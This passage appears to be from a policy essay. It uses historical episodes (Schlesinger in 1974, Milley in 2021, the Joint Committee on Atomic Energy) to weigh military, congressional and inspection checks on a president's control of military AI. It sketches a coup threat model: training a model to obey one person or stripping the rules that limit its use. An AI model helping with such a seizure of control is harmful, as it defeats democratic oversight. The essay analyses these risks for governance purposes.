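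A company has more freedom to refuse a president, as Anthropic showed in February. But *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that AI companies could acquire abilities once associated with states, such as advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that go with them. A company could gain this power by accident if the government came to depend on its AI for critical operations. Outsiders would also struggle to tell what the company was doing. Much of what the public knows about the Pentagon's AI contracts came out through lawsuits.

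### Schlesinger in 1974

One argument for military custody is that a professional officer corps can restrain a civilian leader. Officers swear loyalty to the Constitution, and they must refuse plainly illegal orders. People who make this case often cite two disputed episodes.

In the summer of 1974, President Nixon was close to losing office over Watergate. His Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, later said he had told the military to send him any White House order that had not come through him, and not to act on it. His account appears in *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, part of an official Department of Defense history. It mentions only White House orders in general, although a popular version, repeated in Time, says he was especially worried about nuclear orders. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported that Schlesinger had also looked into which forces could oppose the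 Marines if Nixon called them out, according to UPI's *Schlesinger worried Nixon might call out Marines* (1983).

History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that the story came from Schlesinger alone and that no document supports it. Around the time of the resignation, commanders received messages requesting only vigilance and loyal service. General Bruce Palmer, who led one of the commands, called Schlesinger's message insulting because he thought officers needed no such reminder. A reply on the same site, *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History?*, suggests that no one would have written down such an order. That would explain the lack of documents, but it isn't evidence that the order was given.

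Schlesinger probably did give some such instruction, since he told reporters about it within weeks. There is no sign that Nixon planned to misuse the forces, so nobody knows whom the officers would have obeyed. The episode is also a poor example of a military check, because Schlesinger was a civilian and a former chairman of the AEC. President Ford, Nixon's successor, was furious at the suggestion that commanders might have acted illegally and called Schlesinger's conduct "inexcusable".

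### Milley in 2021

On 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi phoned General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to ask about Trump's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Milley (2021), in *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, recalled telling her that the president alone could authorise a launch "but he doesn't launch them alone". He then gathered senior officers to review the procedures. He reportedly told them that he was part of the process and that they should follow it no matter who called.

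Arms Control Today's *The Military Role in Nuclear Command and Control* (2021) treats the role of General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as a military check on the president. In his own memorandum, Milley described a more limited role. By law he was outside the chain of command, though presidential directives put him in the "chain of communication". The procedures called for a conference to verify the president's order and discuss whether it was legal and proportionate. Milley did not say that he or the conference could veto the order.

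Senator Marco Rubio wanted Milley fired for threatening civilian control, while President Biden expressed confidence in him, according to PolitiFact. Military Times' *Milley denies working to undermine Trump or civilian control of the military* (2021) reported that Milley told the Senate he firmly believed in civilian control. In a letter of 8 January, Senator Markey had asked Milley and the acting Secretary of Defense to go much further and promise not to carry out any order from Trump to use nuclear weapons (Office of Senator Markey, 2021). Markey was also campaigning to give Congress a say in nuclear first strikes, so he was asking a general for a veto he wanted elected legislators to have.

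Rubio's principle is sound, whether or not Milley broke it. If a general is allowed to decide that a president is too dangerous to obey, the general has the final say, and a later general may use that power for worse reasons. Refusing a plainly illegal order is easier to defend, because the officer who refuses does not take command. In an emergency, though, officers may not have time to work out which orders are illegal.

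Either kind of refusal is possible only if orders pass through people. A president with an automated force might need only a few technicians to carry out his order. Congress could require officers and lawyers to approve any use of military AI inside the country, and a president could not lawfully cancel that requirement the way he could cancel a directive. But he might ignore them unless the system was built to wait for their approval.

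### The right to know

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy checked the holders of the bomb without having custody of it. It had members from both parties and could write legislation about what it learned. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department in 1954. The committee also recruited outside experts, including the physicist John Wheeler and the former AEC chairman Gordon Dean, who served on one of its advisory panels.

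The duty to inform did not always work. Ramey complained that although the duty covered pending decisions, the Defense Department reported only "significant" matters, and only after making up its mind. In March 1959 the committee's chairman, Senator Anderson, released a Pentagon report showing that fallout from weapons tests was coming down much faster than the AEC had predicted. An AEC commissioner had held the report since December, and the Pentagon had tried to keep it confidential. Here, military information exposed a mistake by the civilian agency, and the public learned of it because a legislator had access to information from both the military and the agency.

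In 2004 the 9/11 Commission proposed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a model for overseeing intelligence. It thought the existing committees lacked "power, influence and sustained capability", according to Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004). The Congressional Research Service (2004) found basic disagreement about whether a joint committee would strengthen or weaken oversight. A single committee can build expertise, but the agency it oversees then has only one committee to win over. The Joint Committee was enthusiastic about nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and was more likely to demand a bigger programme than a smaller one.

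Congress now divides AI among many committees. The Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) lists, among others, a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology and a House subcommittee that also handles courts and copyright. *42 USC 2259* still requires the Defense, Energy and State Departments to keep Congress informed about nuclear energy. Congress could write a similar duty for frontier AI and extend it to AI companies. Inspectors would need to know who can retrain each model, who can change its instructions, and what orders it has received. Members of the minority party would need their own right to this information, because the president's party might control the committee that receives it.

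Inspection is a better precedent for AI than custody, because a custodian can guard only its own copy of a model, while inspectors could examine every copy they knew about. But inspection can be slow to bring about change. Kennedy ordered locks on nuclear weapons sixteen months after receiving the Holifield report, and a coup might be over in days. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching the preparations for one, such as training a model to obey one person or removing the rules that limited its use.

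They would also need someone able to act on what they found. In 1958 Congress gave itself sixty days to veto certain nuclear agreements with allies, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled out such vetoes. The Court has also barred Congress from carrying out laws itself, so a congressional committee probably could not hold a key that switched off a military AI. An independent office could hold the key and report to the committee, but only if the president could not fire its head for refusing him.
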